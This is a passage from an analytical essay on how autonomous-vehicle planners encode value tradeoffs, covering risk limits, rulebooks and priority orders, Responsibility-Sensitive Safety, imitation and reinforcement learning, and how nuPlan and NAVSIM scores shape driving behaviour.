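One candidate for the threshold is the safety of human drivers. Kauffmann, Fahrenkrog and colleagues (2022), in *Positive risk balance*, report that the European Commission and a German ethics commission, among others, want proof that automated vehicles will be safer than human drivers. Koopman (2024) asks which human driver they mean. A 60-year-old is about 3.5 times safer than a 16-year-old, deaths per mile vary by a factor of 3.4 across US states, and 28% of deaths involve alcohol or other impairment. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds that comparing a new robotaxi on good roads with the average driver is unfair, since that average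 includes old cars and dangerous weather.

Such a benchmark is hard to convert into a limit for a planner. Shetty (2023) puts the human crash rate at one per 500,000 miles, which at 30 miles per hour is one in about 16,700 hours. If a car spent every two-second plan at a risk of 10 millionths, the limit that did best in Geisslinger's simulations, it would be expected to cause one serious injury every 56 hours. That is about 300 times as often as human drivers have a crash of any kind.

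Yet lowering the limit 300-fold would not be right either, because it would turn an average into a ceiling. Human drivers face much greater risk at some moments than at others. Shetty reports that crashes are 170 times as likely per mile during left turns as during lane keeping. A ceiling equal to the human average could rule out turns that careful drivers make every day, while leaving plenty of slack on a straight road. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) instead derives limits for individual driving decisions from overall targets. Its simulations showed a safety benefit from using separate targets for several levels of injury.

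Others want automated vehicles to be several times safer than human drivers. A survey reported in *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018) implies four times safer. The campaign group Families for Safe Streets, writing in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), demands that they be ten times safer on average and never less safe than human drivers in any set of conditions they are designed for. A version published in Streetsblog NYC under the same title (2026) sets a long-term goal of 100 times safer, which is closer to the safety of commercial aviation.

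The campaigners' second requirement is valuable because a good average can hide a dangerous kind of road. But it applies to driving conditions, not to groups of people, so a fleet could meet it while hitting more cyclists than human drivers do, if it protected everyone else well enough. A limit meant to protect vulnerable road users would have to compare their injuries separately.

The third candidate is the consent of the people exposed to the risk. The 2023 paper on maximum acceptable risk compares the problem with the approval of medicines, where regulators weigh risks against benefits. The comparison fits passengers, who choose the ride and benefit from it, much better than pedestrians and cyclists, whom nobody has asked for consent. For them, the closest thing to consent is probably agreement to a general limit, through a vote or a representative panel. This weaker form of consent would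 be a reason to set a lower limit for people outside the car than passengers may accept for themselves.

### Whether the risk estimates are good enough

All these limits depend on risk estimates that may be badly wrong. A slightly wider or narrower bell curve in the prediction can move many manoeuvres across a limit. The estimate also leaves out anyone the detector misses, so a limit of one in 10 million means little if the car fails to notice someone in one of every 100,000 encounters. Critics can fairly object that such a small figure suggests more precision than the software has.

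A weighted cost function uses the same estimates, so dropping the limit would not remove their errors. The errors matter more near a limit, where a tiny change in an estimate can rule a trajectory in or out. A limit also sounds more like a guarantee than a weight does.

Geisslinger and colleagues reply that an explicit limit lets society debate how much risk it will accept in exchange for mobility. They have a point, because existing automotive standards manage risk through implicit knowledge about safety measures, which makes it hard to check the result against any stated criterion (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024). But Geisslinger and colleagues also say that better decisions depend on a reliable risk assessment. A useful debate depends on one too, because people who agree to a limit of one in 100,000 will assume that the number is the actual risk on the road.

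A large fleet can at least test that assumption. The service in the example makes a million manoeuvres a day. If it went 30 days without a serious injury, the operator could be 95% confident that the average risk of serious injury was below one in 10 million per manoeuvre. Deaths are rarer and would take much longer to assess. The average wouldn't show whether each manoeuvre stayed within the limit, but the operator could group manoeuvres by estimated risk and check whether the groups rated more dangerous led to more injuries. It should also publish how often its planner found no valid trajectory, since the limit does not constrain the car at those moments.

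## Rules and priority orders in place of weights

A risk threshold limits how much danger a planner can accept to save time. Some designers extend that idea to the planner's other goals. They turn some goals into rules the planner must follow however much time breaking them would save, or they rank all the goals in a fixed order of priority. With either method, designers don't have to decide how many seconds a cyclist's safety is worth.

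### Duties as constraints, outcomes as costs

Two schools of moral philosophy translate easily into a planner's mathematics. In deontological ethics, whether an act is right depends on whether it breaks a duty, and a planner can treat duties as hard constraints. In consequentialism, it depends on the act's results, which a planner can treat as costs. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) explained this mapping and tried it in simulation. *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan and colleagues, 2017) then applied it to a vehicle controller.

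A simulated car on a two-lane road with a shoulder comes to an obstacle blocking its lane. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there, leaving the traffic behind it with a bigger obstacle to get past. If the boundaries are soft constraints, which the car may break at a cost, it can pass on the left when nothing is coming, or use the shoulder when the other lane is too dangerous. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) reports experiments with an autonomous vehicle on a similar road, where the choice of constraints and costs again affected how it drove.

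Hard constraints can conflict, leaving no trajectory that satisfies them all. The usual solution is to add a slack variable, which measures how far a trajectory breaks a constraint, and to penalize it heavily in the cost function. Gerdes and Thornton suggest making the penalty highest for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, lower for hitting another vehicle and lowest for hitting any other object. These penalties are cost weights, so weights still determine which constraint the planner breaks when constraints conflict.

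A car can follow this order by identifying types of objects, without forecasting injuries. But if it followed the order strictly, it would crash head-on into an occupied car rather than bump a cyclist at low speed. Gerdes and Thornton concede that the results won't always be the best possible, but think society might accept that in return for a clear rule.

### One scene under three rankings

Lexicographic planning replaces the heavy penalties with a strict order. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. The planner works through its goals in the same way:

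1. Minimise c_1.
2. Minimise c_2 while keeping c_1 at its minimum.
3. Minimise c_3 while keeping c_1 and c_2 at their minimums.

Wang and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Ethical Decision-Making Platform in Autonomous Vehicles with Lexicographic Optimization Based Model Predictive Controller*.

Suppose a cyclist has stopped to fix a puncture and is blocking most of a lane. The road has a solid centre line, another car is approaching, and the rules ask for 1.5 metres of clearance from cyclists. None of the four options leads to a predicted collision:

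| Option | Oncoming car must brake | Clearance missing | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the cyclist leaves | no | 0 | 0 | 5 minutes |
| Squeeze past within the lane | no | 1 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line now | yes | 0 | 1 m | 0 |
| Cross after the oncoming car has passed | no | 0 | 1 m | 8 seconds |

The choice depends on the order of the goals:

| Order, most important first | Result |
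|---|---|
| Oncoming car, clearance, solid line, delay | Wait |
| Oncoming car, clearance, delay, solid line | Cross after the oncoming car has passed |
| Oncoming car, solid line, delay, clearance | Squeeze past |

Most drivers would probably choose the second result. The first order keeps the car waiting for the cyclist, even for an hour, and the third lets it pass her with half a metre of clearance. All three orders sound reasonable, and an engineer could pick any of them without setting any weights.

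### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a more flexible kind of ranking that the self-driving company nuTonomy used in its cars. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a collision rule might measure the energy transferred to human bodies.

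A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), one rule can outrank another, or the two can be equal or incomparable. A trajectory is at least as good as an alternative if, for every rule it violates more badly, the alternative violates some higher-ranked rule more badly.

Suppose a rulebook for the puncture scene puts protecting the oncoming car first and not staying blocked second, with clearance and the solid line below both but not ranked against each other. It rules out both waiting and crossing immediately, but doesn't establish whether squeezing past is better than crossing later. Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because regulators can fix the most important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car still has to choose a maneuver, so developers fill the gaps before it drives. In this scene,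 the manufacturer would decide how close its cars pass to cyclists.

The nuTonomy team tried ranking clearance and lane keeping in both orders, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked first, and stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping did.

Another of their experiments made a crash unavoidable. False data led the planner, driving at 9.5 metres per second, to detect two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards it. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions that would be its fault ranked above collisions caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way. This ranking puts blame ahead of impact speed, so the planner chooses a harder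 crash to avoid being at fault.

Censi and colleagues reported about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production code and estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They wanted national or global regulation to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate.

### The assumptions behind a safe distance

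Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, starts from the fact that no car can stop others from hitting it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore set a narrower goal, that the car should never cause a crash. One of their rules is not to hit anyone from behind, which they turn into a minimum following distance:

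d_min = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_r) − v_f² / (2 · b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes at b_f, the hardest braking the designers allow for. The rear car accelerates at a until it reacts, then brakes at b_r, the gentlest braking the rule permits. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

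The table shows the distance for two cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *a* = 2 m/s². The values are invented for illustration.

| Reaction time | Rear car's braking | Front car's hardest braking | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 36 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 14 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | no limit | 47 m |

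If the designers assume that nobody ahead will brake harder than 6 m/s², the car may follow at 14 metres. If the vehicle in front then brakes at 8 m/s², the car can hit it despite having kept the required distance. A longer distance would protect the people in front but slow traffic and invite other drivers to cut in.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say openly that these parameters trade safety against usefulness. If there were no limit on how hard the front car could brake, every car would have to treat the one ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the parameters.

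In a similar formula for cars driving towards each other, the car on the wrong side of the road is expected to brake harder. Suppose the ego vehicle crosses the centre line to pass the cyclist, and both it and the oncoming car are travelling at 15 metres per second. With the other values from the table's first row, the minimum gap is 80 metres if the designers expect the oncoming driver to brake at 3 m/s², and 62 metres if they expect 5 m/s². The second assumption saves the passenger time by relying on the oncoming driver to brake harder.

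*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that the RSS rules for driving forwards and braking prevent collisions. Such a proof holds only when traffic behaves as the model assumes, and it gives no reason to choose one braking rate over another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that RSS distinguishes assertive from aggressive driving, and that this distinction depends on what a society accepts.

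### The duty of care

In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues take their ranking from American law. The group includes Gerdes. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), it also includes collaborators at Ford, which was using the work to develop requirements for automated vehicles.

In one proposed priority order, an automated car must first meet its duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others, towards every road user. Avoiding collisions comes second and obeying the traffic code third. The law already allows some exceptions to the code. A Texas court found that a driver may leave the lane to avoid a cyclist who has strayed out of a bike lane, if doing so is prudent.

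The planner represents the duty of care as an envelope, a minimum distance from other road users that can vary with speed, weather and the type of road user. In one example, a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road and the planner's car can't stop in time. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the double yellow line to avoid the pedestrian. If there is oncoming traffic, the car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian, because swerving would bring an uninvolved driver inside the envelope.

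Gerdes argues that people who follow the rules should be able to trust an automated car not to involve them in someone else's crash. This is a good reason not to swerve into the oncoming car, but a much weaker reason not to pass uncomfortably close to it. The principles forbid both because the envelope extends beyond the point of contact, so the pedestrian could die just to avoid frightening another driver. D'Amato and colleagues recognise that an overly large envelope would rule out useful evasive manoeuvres. Its size therefore determines how small a danger to the oncoming driver can stop the car from saving the pedestrian.

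In the puncture scene, the car can stop, so no emergency justifies breaking an explicit ban on crossing the line. It may cross only if the local code makes an exception for obstructions and the way is clear. In 2016, Gerdes and Thornton leaned towards treating traffic laws as costs, since human drivers often do. The 2022 principles instead require strict compliance, so that a change in the law reliably changes how the cars drive. D'Amato and colleagues admit that this may slow journeys.

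### How tolerances bring weights back

A strict priority order implies an extreme exchange rate, in which any gain on a higher-priority rule, however small, is worth any loss on a lower-priority one. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) compares a trajectory that scores 3.005 on the higher-priority rule and 100 on the lower-priority one with a trajectory that scores 3.006 and 2. The strict order picks the first because its score on the higher-priority rule is 0.001 smaller.

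They solve this by sorting violations into steps. Driving 0.5 km/h over the speed limit might fall into the same step as driving 1 km/h over it, while driving 10 km/h over might fall into a higher one. When two trajectories are in the same step on the higher-priority rule, the planner compares them on the lower-priority rule.

Halder and colleagues then combine the steps into one score by giving each rule its own group of binary digits, because ordinary optimisation software needs a single number to minimise. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) also converts fully ranked rulebooks into a single score. In Halder's example, a car has to get past a broken-down vehicle. The collision rule has one violation step, the progress rule six and the lane rule three, so the score works out as:

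score = 32 · collision + 4 · progress + lane

This is a weighted sum that respects the ranking, because even the worst lane violation adds only 3, less than one step of lost progress. The tradeoff now depends on where the designer puts the boundaries between steps. If clearance has 20-centimetre steps, the planner may give up almost 20 centimetres of a cyclist's clearance to save one second, but won't cross into the next step to save an hour. Full compliance also has a step to itself, so a path that leaves 1.49 metres instead of 1.5 still loses to a five-minute wait. A designer who wants to avoid that has to relax the rule itself.

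Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, use weights to approximate a priority order among rules. They sort nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. Optimising one tier after another would take several calculations per planning cycle, so their planner optimises all four at once and gives each tier a much larger penalty weight than the one below. They state that a large enough gain in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one. The penalties are squared, so small violations add almost nothing to the total penalty, even when the rule broken is the one against getting too close to other vehicles.

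Each tier still sets exchange rates between its rules. All the rules in a tier share one slack variable at each moment, set by the worst violation. As printed, the formulas penalize driving 1 metre per second over the speed limit as much as straying 1 metre too far from the route. Doing both at once adds no more to the tier's penalty than doing one.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the planner in 150 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, its average compliance was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human drivers'. However, its compliance was 2.3 points lower for the speed limit and 2.1 points lower for the rule to stay on the drivable surface, mostly in scenarios where its path differed greatly from the human's.

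Rulebooks can contain weights too. Censi and colleagues let developers combine equally ranked rules into a weighted sum, and in a test near an intersection, the choice of weight affected where the car moved into its lane.

### Whether people can read a ranking

Defenders of rankings can accept all of this and still argue that a ranking is easier to read and dispute. Gerdes and Thornton hope that programmers, regulators and road users will discuss the priorities openly. Hajieghrary's planner, for example, puts keeping a following distance in the lowest tier, below comfort. The safety tier still penalises getting dangerously close, but a reader can see the order at once and ask whether comfort should come before following distance. To find a similar problem in Apollo's weights, the reader would need to know the scale of every term.

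The planner also records how far it broke each rule in every cycle, so an investigator can check which rule it violated. Halder and colleagues propose that a remote operator or an automated system should approve any deliberate violation beforehand, and that the car should carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre if it gets no approval. A human could approve a violation for a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle, but could hardly do so in time for one about to hit a pedestrian. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) does not change the planner, but evaluates the trajectory it chose by how well it fits the reasons of the people involved. Its example is a car behind a slow cyclist on a road with double solid yellow lines.

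The defenders' reply is weaker for the numbers inside the rules. "Safety before comfort" doesn't specify the required clearance, the size of a violation step or the assumed braking of the car ahead. Many of these planners also express their rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that question whether people can interpret it. Manufacturers would have to publish the numbers along with the ranking, but a cycling group could then argue about 1.5 metres of clearance without learning how the planner works, which it could hardly do with a collision weight of 5.

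## Value choices in learned planners and benchmark scores

In a learned planner, a neural network turns sensor data into a trajectory. The code may contain no rule, ranking or cost weight for cyclists, but the car still passes them at some distance, which depends on how developers trained the network. They can train it to copy human drivers, to minimise a cost function inferred from human driving, or to maximise rewards for good results in simulation. Many recent planners are first trained to copy human drivers and then trained further in simulation.

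### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, developers adjust the network until its trajectories match recorded human ones. A common measure of the mismatch is the squared distance between the two:

error = |x_1 − h_1|² + |x_2 − h_2|² + …

Here x is the planned position and h is the human driver's position at the same instant. The formula has no term for risk or delay, so the network learns whatever tradeoff the drivers made between them. If the drivers yield less often to some groups of pedestrians, the network can learn to do the same.

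The formula also penalises a path half a metre too close to a cyclist the same as one half a metre too far away. Suppose half of all drivers stay directly behind the cyclist and the other half move 3 metres to the side to pass. The single path with the smallest average error is 1.5 metres to the side. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and the cyclist 0.6 metres wide, the drivers who pass leave a gap of 1.8 metres, while the averaged path leaves only 0.3 metres. Many planners avoid this by proposing several trajectories, but they then need a way to choose between them.

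Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few crashes, so nearly every close pass in them ends well. If a close pass has a collision probability of 0.0002, there is an 82% chance that 1,000 recorded passes include no collision. The network therefore learns from data that includes the time drivers saved but almost no evidence of the danger.

Developers also choose which drives to train the network on. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 drivers pass a cyclist at 1 metre and the other 400 pass at 1.8 metres. A network that learns the average leaves 1.32 metres. If someone first deletes every pass closer than 1.5 metres, it leaves 1.8. One line in a data-preparation script can therefore change how much room the car leaves, just as a cost weight can. A filter can also do harm by accident, since deleting drives with hard braking to teach a smoother ride would delete many of the drives in which somebody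 stopped for a child.

### Inferring a cost function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from what drivers did to the cost function that would best explain it. A common version assumes that drivers usually choose the cheaper option but sometimes don't, and that the odds depend on the difference in cost:

probability of a trajectory ∝ exp(−cost)

Take the cost function with one weight for delay and one for collision probability, and a close pass that adds 0.0002 to that probability. Suppose 88% of drivers pass when it saves 4 seconds, and 50% when it saves 2 seconds. The logarithm of the odds is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second:

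4 · w_t − 0.0002 · w_p = 2

2 · w_t − 0.0002 · w_p = 0

The solution is a delay weight of 1 and a collision weight of 10,000. These are the weights from the earlier overtaking example, but here they come from drivers' behaviour instead of an engineer's judgement.

This method produces weights that people can read and dispute, but it treats drivers' mistakes as their values. If these drivers believed the added risk was only 0.00002, their choices imply a collision weight of 100,000, and the fitted weight understates how much they care about the cyclist by a factor of ten. An engineer still has to choose the terms, and anything left out gets a weight of zero, however much drivers care about it.

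### How nuPlan and NAVSIM score a drive

In reinforcement learning, the planner tries trajectories in simulation and learns to prefer those that score well on a reward function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed. Developers often take this function from a benchmark built to rank planners.

nuPlan, a benchmark from the self-driving company Motional, simulates 15 seconds of driving per scenario and scores the result from 0 to 1:

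score = C · A · D · P · (5 · TTC + 5 · progress + 4 · speed limit + 2 · comfort) / 16

The four multipliers cover collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving direction and minimum progress. The score is zero if the ego vehicle does any of the following:

- has an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist
- has at-fault collisions with more than one object, such as traffic cones
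- leaves the drivable area by more than 0.3 metres
- drives more than 6 metres against the traffic within a second
- covers less than 20% of the distance the human driver covered.

In nuPlan, a single at-fault collision with an object halves the score, as does driving 2 to 6 metres against traffic. (The documentation's table also gives driving direction a weight of 5, but its description of the score treats it as a multiplier.) nuPlan calculates how violent each at-fault collision was but leaves this out of the score, so a planner that bumps a pedestrian at walking pace gets the same zero as one that kills a pedestrian.

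The ego vehicle is at fault in a collision if it hits something stationary, hits a moving road user with its front, or has a side collision while it isn't fully inside one lane. The score doesn't count collisions in which another road user hits the ego vehicle from behind or while it is stopped, or side collisions while it is fully inside its lane. These exclusions are reasonable because, in the simpler simulations, other road users follow their recorded paths and may drive straight through a car that isn't where the human driver was.

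But the exclusions also cover a car that squeezes past a moving cyclist within the lane and hits her with its side. The time-to-collision (TTC) check gives her little protection. TTC is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their speed and heading, and it only has to stay above 0.95 seconds. A car can pass her with 5 centimetres to spare and still get full marks, because their projected outlines never touch and the check usually skips her once she is beside the car.

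The threshold is also lenient for obstacles straight ahead. At 50 km/h, a car gets full marks until it is 13.2 metres from a stationary cyclist, even though braking to a stop at 8 m/s² takes 12.1 metres.

NAVSIM, which uses nuPlan's recordings, scores four-second trajectories. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced its second version. The table shows which terms multiply the score and which have a weight in the average:

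| Term | nuPlan | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | multiplier | multiplier | multiplier |
| Drivable area | multiplier | multiplier | multiplier |
| Driving direction | multiplier | none | multiplier |
| Traffic lights | none | none | multiplier |
| Minimum progress | multiplier | none | none |
| Time to collision | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Progress | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Speed limit | 4 | none | none |
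| Comfort | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2 |
| Lane keeping | none | none | 2 |

NAVSIM's collision multiplier is also 0 for hitting a road user and 0.5 for hitting a static object. Neither version penalises speeding directly. The score discourages it only by capping progress at 1, which limits what a planner gains by speeding.

In version 2, other vehicles react to the ego vehicle, while pedestrians still follow their recorded paths. The planner first drives the recorded scene, then several artificial follow-up scenes that start near where it might have ended up. The final score is the recorded scene's score multiplied by a weighted average of the follow-up scores.

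Version 2 also has a filter for human behaviour. According to NAVSIM's *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)*, if the human driver in the recording scored zero on a term, the planner gets full marks for that term whatever it does. This keeps the benchmark from penalising a car that briefly enters the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. But if the human driver came too close to the vehicle ahead, the planner can do the same without losing marks on that term. According to GitPedia's *Navsim*, a mirror of the project's page, the developers fixed an error in this filter in September 2025. *DriveFuture* (2026) labels scores from before and after the fix separately.

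### How much progress a crash is worth

Within one scene, no amount of progress makes up for hitting a pedestrian. But a planner can't be certain whether a trajectory will end in a collision, and its overall result is an average over many scenes, so progress in some scenes can make up for a collision in another.

Suppose a cautious trajectory covers 80% of the reference distance and a bold one covers all of it, and both get full marks on everything else unless they crash. In NAVSIM v1, the cautious one scores (5 · 0.8 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.917. The bold one has the higher expected score as long as its chance of hitting a road user is below one in 12. In NAVSIM v2 and nuPlan, where progress has a smaller share of the total weight, the break-even chance is one in 16. For hitting a single traffic cone, it is one in 6 in NAVSIM v1 and one in 8 in the other two.

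In four seconds, the bold trajectory covers 40 metres and the cautious one covers 32. The 8-metre difference equals 0.8 seconds of travel at a reference speed of 10 metres per second. The two trajectories therefore score equally under NAVSIM v1 when the bold one causes about one collision for every 10 seconds it saves. For the planner with a collision weight of 10,000, the break-even point was one collision for every 10,000 seconds saved.

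A planner trained on NAVSIM can usually make good progress at much less risk than this, so it won't necessarily crash in every twelfth scene. But the score gives almost no reason to prefer a collision risk of one in a million to one in 10,000 if the riskier trajectory covers even 1% more distance. The difference in risk would also rarely show up in a simulation with a limited number of scenes.

The progress term also rewards driving further than people do. NAVSIM compares each trajectory's progress with that of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that has complete information about the scene. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists a human score of 94.8 out of 100 on version 1. The human drivers get full marks for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but only 87.5 for progress, which accounts for nearly all the missing points. PDM-Closed gets 99.9 for progress but only 89.9 for time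 to collision, so it probably gains some of its distance by driving closer to others. To beat the human score, a planner has to cover more ground than the human drivers did.

The score also depends on the labels. nuPlan's labels come from perception software, which can make mistakes. If the software labels a person as a generic object, hitting her halves the score. If it misses her, hitting her doesn't change the score, so training on that score would not teach a planner to avoid her.

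### When the benchmark becomes the reward

Several recent models use the NAVSIM score directly as their reward. *FocusDrive* (2026) proposes several plans for the same scene, scores each with the version 1 formula and makes the above-average ones more likely. In *ReCogDrive* (2025), reinforcement learning in a simulator raised the NAVSIM score by 2.8 points to 89.6. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the benchmark's score both to build the reward and to evaluate the finished planner. The organisers chose weights of 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision and 2 for comfort to rank entries, but in these models the weights also affect how the car drives.

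Other developers use the weights less directly. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets most of its reward weights by the relative importance of the terms in the NAVSIM score. It gives similarity to the human driver a weight of only 0.1, to put safety ahead of style. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a second network to predict the NAVSIM score and uses the prediction as the reward. This raised one model's driving score in another test from 40.2 to 51.4. The predicted scores still differ from the calculated ones, so anyone studying which priorities the planner learned would have to examine the second network too.

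The training method can change the tradeoff even when the reward stays the same. A popular method called GRPO takes the scores of several plans for one scene, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose two plans in one scene score 1 and 0.95 because one is slightly slower, while in another scene one plan scores 1 and the other scores 0 because it hits a pedestrian. GRPO converts both pairs of scores to +1 and −1, so it pushes the network as hard to avoid a small delay as to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

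A variant, Dr. GRPO, skips the division. *NoRD* (2026) trained the same base model with both methods, using the NAVSIM score as part of the reward:

| Sub-score | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collisions | 91.9 | 97.6 |
| Time to collision | 80.1 | 93.5 |
| Progress | 80.1 | 79.3 |

The second model was much safer and scored less than one point lower on progress. Someone who inspected only the reward function would have expected the two models to drive alike.

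The multipliers can also make training harder. If every plan the network tries in a scene ends in a crash, they all score zero, so the network can't learn that a gentle crash is better than a violent one. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that training directly on the version 2 score can be unstable for similar reasons. Its alternatives include a weighted sum of four terms, with either equal weights of 0.25 or weights of 0.1, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.05. The researchers based the unequal weights on how the model drove before this training, so the 0.8 reflects what the model was bad at and not necessarily a judgment that this term matters 16 times as much as the last one.

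Learned planners also keep human driving habits after reinforcement learning. *ReCogDrive* keeps a term that rewards resemblance to human driving, and training collapsed when the term's weight was only 0.001. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) runs imitation learning and reinforcement learning in parallel rather than in sequence.

### Risk as a limit during training

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, keep risk out of the reward and limit it separately, an approach called safe reinforcement learning. In November 2025 they revised the paper and renamed it *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. The details below come from the August version.

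During each drive, their planner collects rewards and also runs up a cost. In ethical mode, the cost combines Geisslinger's Bayes, equality and maximin terms with equal weights. In selfish mode, it includes only the average risk to the ego vehicle. Training looks for the highest expected reward J that keeps the expected total cost D within a limit η. To do so, it maximises

J − λ · (D − η)

and adjusts λ along the way, raising it when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. λ is a cost weight, since it determines how much reward the planner gives up to reduce risk, but the training process sets it. The engineer sets η instead. Li and Okhrin tried 0.6, 0.75 and 1. It is hard to debate these values publicly, because the cost adds up weighted risks and harms over a whole drive and doesn't correspond to a number of injuries.

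The reward also contains value judgements. Reaching the destination adds 25 points. The penalty is 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road, so on these penalties alone, hitting a car scores better than swerving off the road. Driving at the desired speed adds 0.7 points per 0.1-second time step, so about two seconds of it offset the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. The full loss from a collision is larger, because it also ends the drive and forfeits all later rewards.

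Li and Okhrin trained the planner in simulation on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo in US cities and tested it on 75 others. A "standard" planner had no risk terms. Another had them as a fixed penalty in the reward instead of a limit. Two more were versions of the full planner, one without its memory of earlier moments and one without a mechanism that replays rare, dangerous moments more often during training. With a limit of 1, only the full planner learned to stay within it. The table shows the average risks in the test:

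| Planner | Ego vehicle | Other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish penalty | 0.040 | 0.164 |
| Ethical penalty | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Selfish limit of 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical limit of 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Even the selfish limit cut the risk to others by three-quarters compared with the standard planner, because avoiding a crash also protects the people the car would have hit. The ethical limit cut it further. The limit did better than the penalty, but a larger penalty might have closed some of the gap.

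The effect of tightening the limit is less clear. In ethical mode, risk to others fell from 0.099 to 0.088 to 0.071. In selfish mode, it rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099, although Li and Okhrin describe a reduction in both modes. The results within each mode vary about as much as the averages, so small differences between averages mean little.

The ethical planner was also safer for its own passengers at the two stricter limits. This surprised Li and Okhrin, who suggest that considerate driving benefits everyone. That may be true, but there is a simpler explanation. Both modes had the same numerical limit, and the selfish cost leaves out other people's risk, which is usually larger, so the selfish planner could probably meet its limit more easily. Once it did, it had no reason to reduce the ego vehicle's risk any further.

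One test scenario resembles the overtaking case. The car is behind a cyclist on a two-way road, with dense traffic in the other lane. The standard planner and the two reduced versions of the full planner try to overtake with very little room. The full planner in ethical mode stays behind the cyclist. This is encouraging, especially because the risk formula makes this behaviour hard to learn. To save computing time, the formula first checks whether the outlines of the car and the cyclist overlap on their expected paths, and if they don't, it sets the collision probability to zero. A pass that leaves the cyclist 10 centimetres therefore counts as free of risk if everyone moves as expected.

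The planner also had perfect information about where everyone was, so the tests can't show how it would treat people a real detector misses. The abstract of the November version reports 25 to 45% fewer conflicts at comparable task success rates, based on two benchmarks and five training runs.

### What remains open to inspection

A planner that turns camera images into a trajectory has millions or billions of weights, and no single one sets how much a second of travel time counts. If the planner passes cyclists too closely, an engineer has to change the data or the reward, retrain the network and check that nothing else got worse, rather than correct one number.

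Some designs keep part of the tradeoff readable. The planner in *Driving on Registers* predicts separate scores for collisions, time to collision, progress and comfort for each candidate trajectory, then combines them using weights that developers can change after training. For NAVSIM v1, *Driving on Registers* kept the benchmark's weights. For version 2, it raised the weight of time to collision from 5 to 14 and that of progress from 5 to 15, left comfort at 2, and checked the change on validation scenes. Comfort's weight fell from 40% to 13% of the weight of progress. A regulator could ask about that change, but the scores themselves still come from a network that may misjudge the danger to a cyclist.

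For other learned planners, a regulator can ask for the rules used to select drives for the training data, the full reward function, and the training method. The *NoRD* results are a good reason to insist on the training method. These records show what developers encouraged, but the planner may have learned something else.

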